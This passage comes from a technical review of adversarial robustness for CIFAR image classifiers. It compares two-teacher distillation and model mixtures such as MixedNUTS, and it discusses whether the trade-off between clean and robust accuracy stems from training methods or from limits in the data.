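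Here *S* is the student, $T_{\text{clean}}$ and $T_{\text{robust}}$ are the teachers, *x′* is an attacked version of *x*, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weight *b* sets the balance between the teachers.

The two teachers pull the student in opposite directions, so the method adjusts each teacher's temperature until their predictions are equally uncertain on average. It also changes the weights during training so that the student learns from both at a similar pace. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) found that an earlier version of this method achieved high clean accuracy but was seldom the most robust.

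Takahashi and colleagues train a student to match its teachers' internal features as well as their outputs. The student is a small ResNet, and its robust teacher is a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10. Adding a standard teacher raised clean accuracy by less than a point and left robustness almost unchanged. The benefit depended on the student's size. Students with only 1 million parameters were less robust with two teachers than with one, perhaps because they had too little capacity to learn from both.

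The next table compares these approaches with mixing on CIFAR-10. Each row shows the change from a comparable robust network, and the mixtures faced adaptive versions of AutoAttack:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Networks run per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Alignment, ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% | 1 |
| Distillation from two teachers | 83.25% → 84.02% | 51.81% → 51.89% | 1 |
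| Mixture with a gate, smaller models | 84.92% → 91.51% | 53.09% → 42.66% | 3 |
| MixedNUTS | 93.27% → 95.19% | 71.07% → 69.71% | 2 |

Retraining and distillation slightly improved both clean accuracy and robustness, while mixing gained more clean accuracy but lost some robustness. The approaches can be combined because a better-trained network can serve as h. That network would still need the right confidence margins, which none of these training papers measured.

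The ranking of the approaches also depends on how clean and robust accuracy are combined. Takahashi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use the harmonic mean, which penalizes a low value of either. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raises this score from 54.5 to 55.6, but the gated mixture lowers it to 53.2, even though it gains ten points of clean accuracy and loses four of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS lowers the score slightly, from 80.7 to 80.5. With the arithmetic mean, all three mixtures beat h. Bunzel reports clean and robust accuracy separately, because any combined score hides the two individual values.

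### Is the trade-off a failure of training?

One reading of these results is that earlier training methods fell short of what is achievable. Two networks and the formula that combines them can be written as one larger network, which has a better balance of accuracy and robustness than TRADES produced with the same architecture for each half. Neither half was retrained, so the information needed for the better balance was already in the two networks. Wang and colleagues also blame the training method, because they could change a network's clean accuracy without changing its robustness.

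The combined network is about twice the size of either part, so its existence does not prove that a network of the original size could do as well. It also does not show how to train one, and the two-teacher students performed far worse than the combined network.

### Could the data impose a limit?

The other reading is that some conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data, in which case mixing cannot remove it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarizes two influential arguments for this view. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict for some data distributions. Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that help classify unaltered images but that small perturbations can change.

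An invented example shows how such a limit works. Suppose every picture shows a cat or a dog and has a texture and a shape. The texture always matches the true class, but an attacker can change it. The shape matches the true class only 90% of the time, but no attacker can change it. A classifier that follows texture has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that follows shape has 90% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy.

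A picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of a dog could be an unaltered dog with a misleading shape or a cat whose texture an attacker has changed. The picture is identical in both cases, so no classifier can get both right. This includes a mixed classifier, even one with a gate or router, because it still gives one answer for each picture. Correcting the shape-based classifier's mistake on the dog would make it wrong on the attacked cat, so recovering clean accuracy in this example always reduces robustness.

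Real datasets may not contain this kind of conflict. It arises only if unaltered pictures of different classes are so similar that an attacker could change one into the other. Bai and colleagues cite researchers who argue that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on the standard benchmarks. But even if such a classifier exists, a network may not be able to learn it from the available training images.

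Wang and colleagues analyse that problem in a simplified model where each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. One labelled example is enough to learn an accurate ordinary classifier, but the gap between the bounds on ordinary and robust error grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}/\log d$, where *d* is the number of input values. On the order of $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled examples can close this gap, so the trade-off in this model comes from a shortage of data. The gains from unlabelled images on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this explanation, and so is the improvement in mixtures when g is trained on millions of other photographs.

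The two readings are compatible, because a mixture can only show that a particular combination of accuracy and robustness is possible. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS reached 83.08% clean accuracy and a measured robust accuracy of 41.80%. The theoretical limits apply to simplified distributions, so they don't establish how much better a classifier could do on real photographs.
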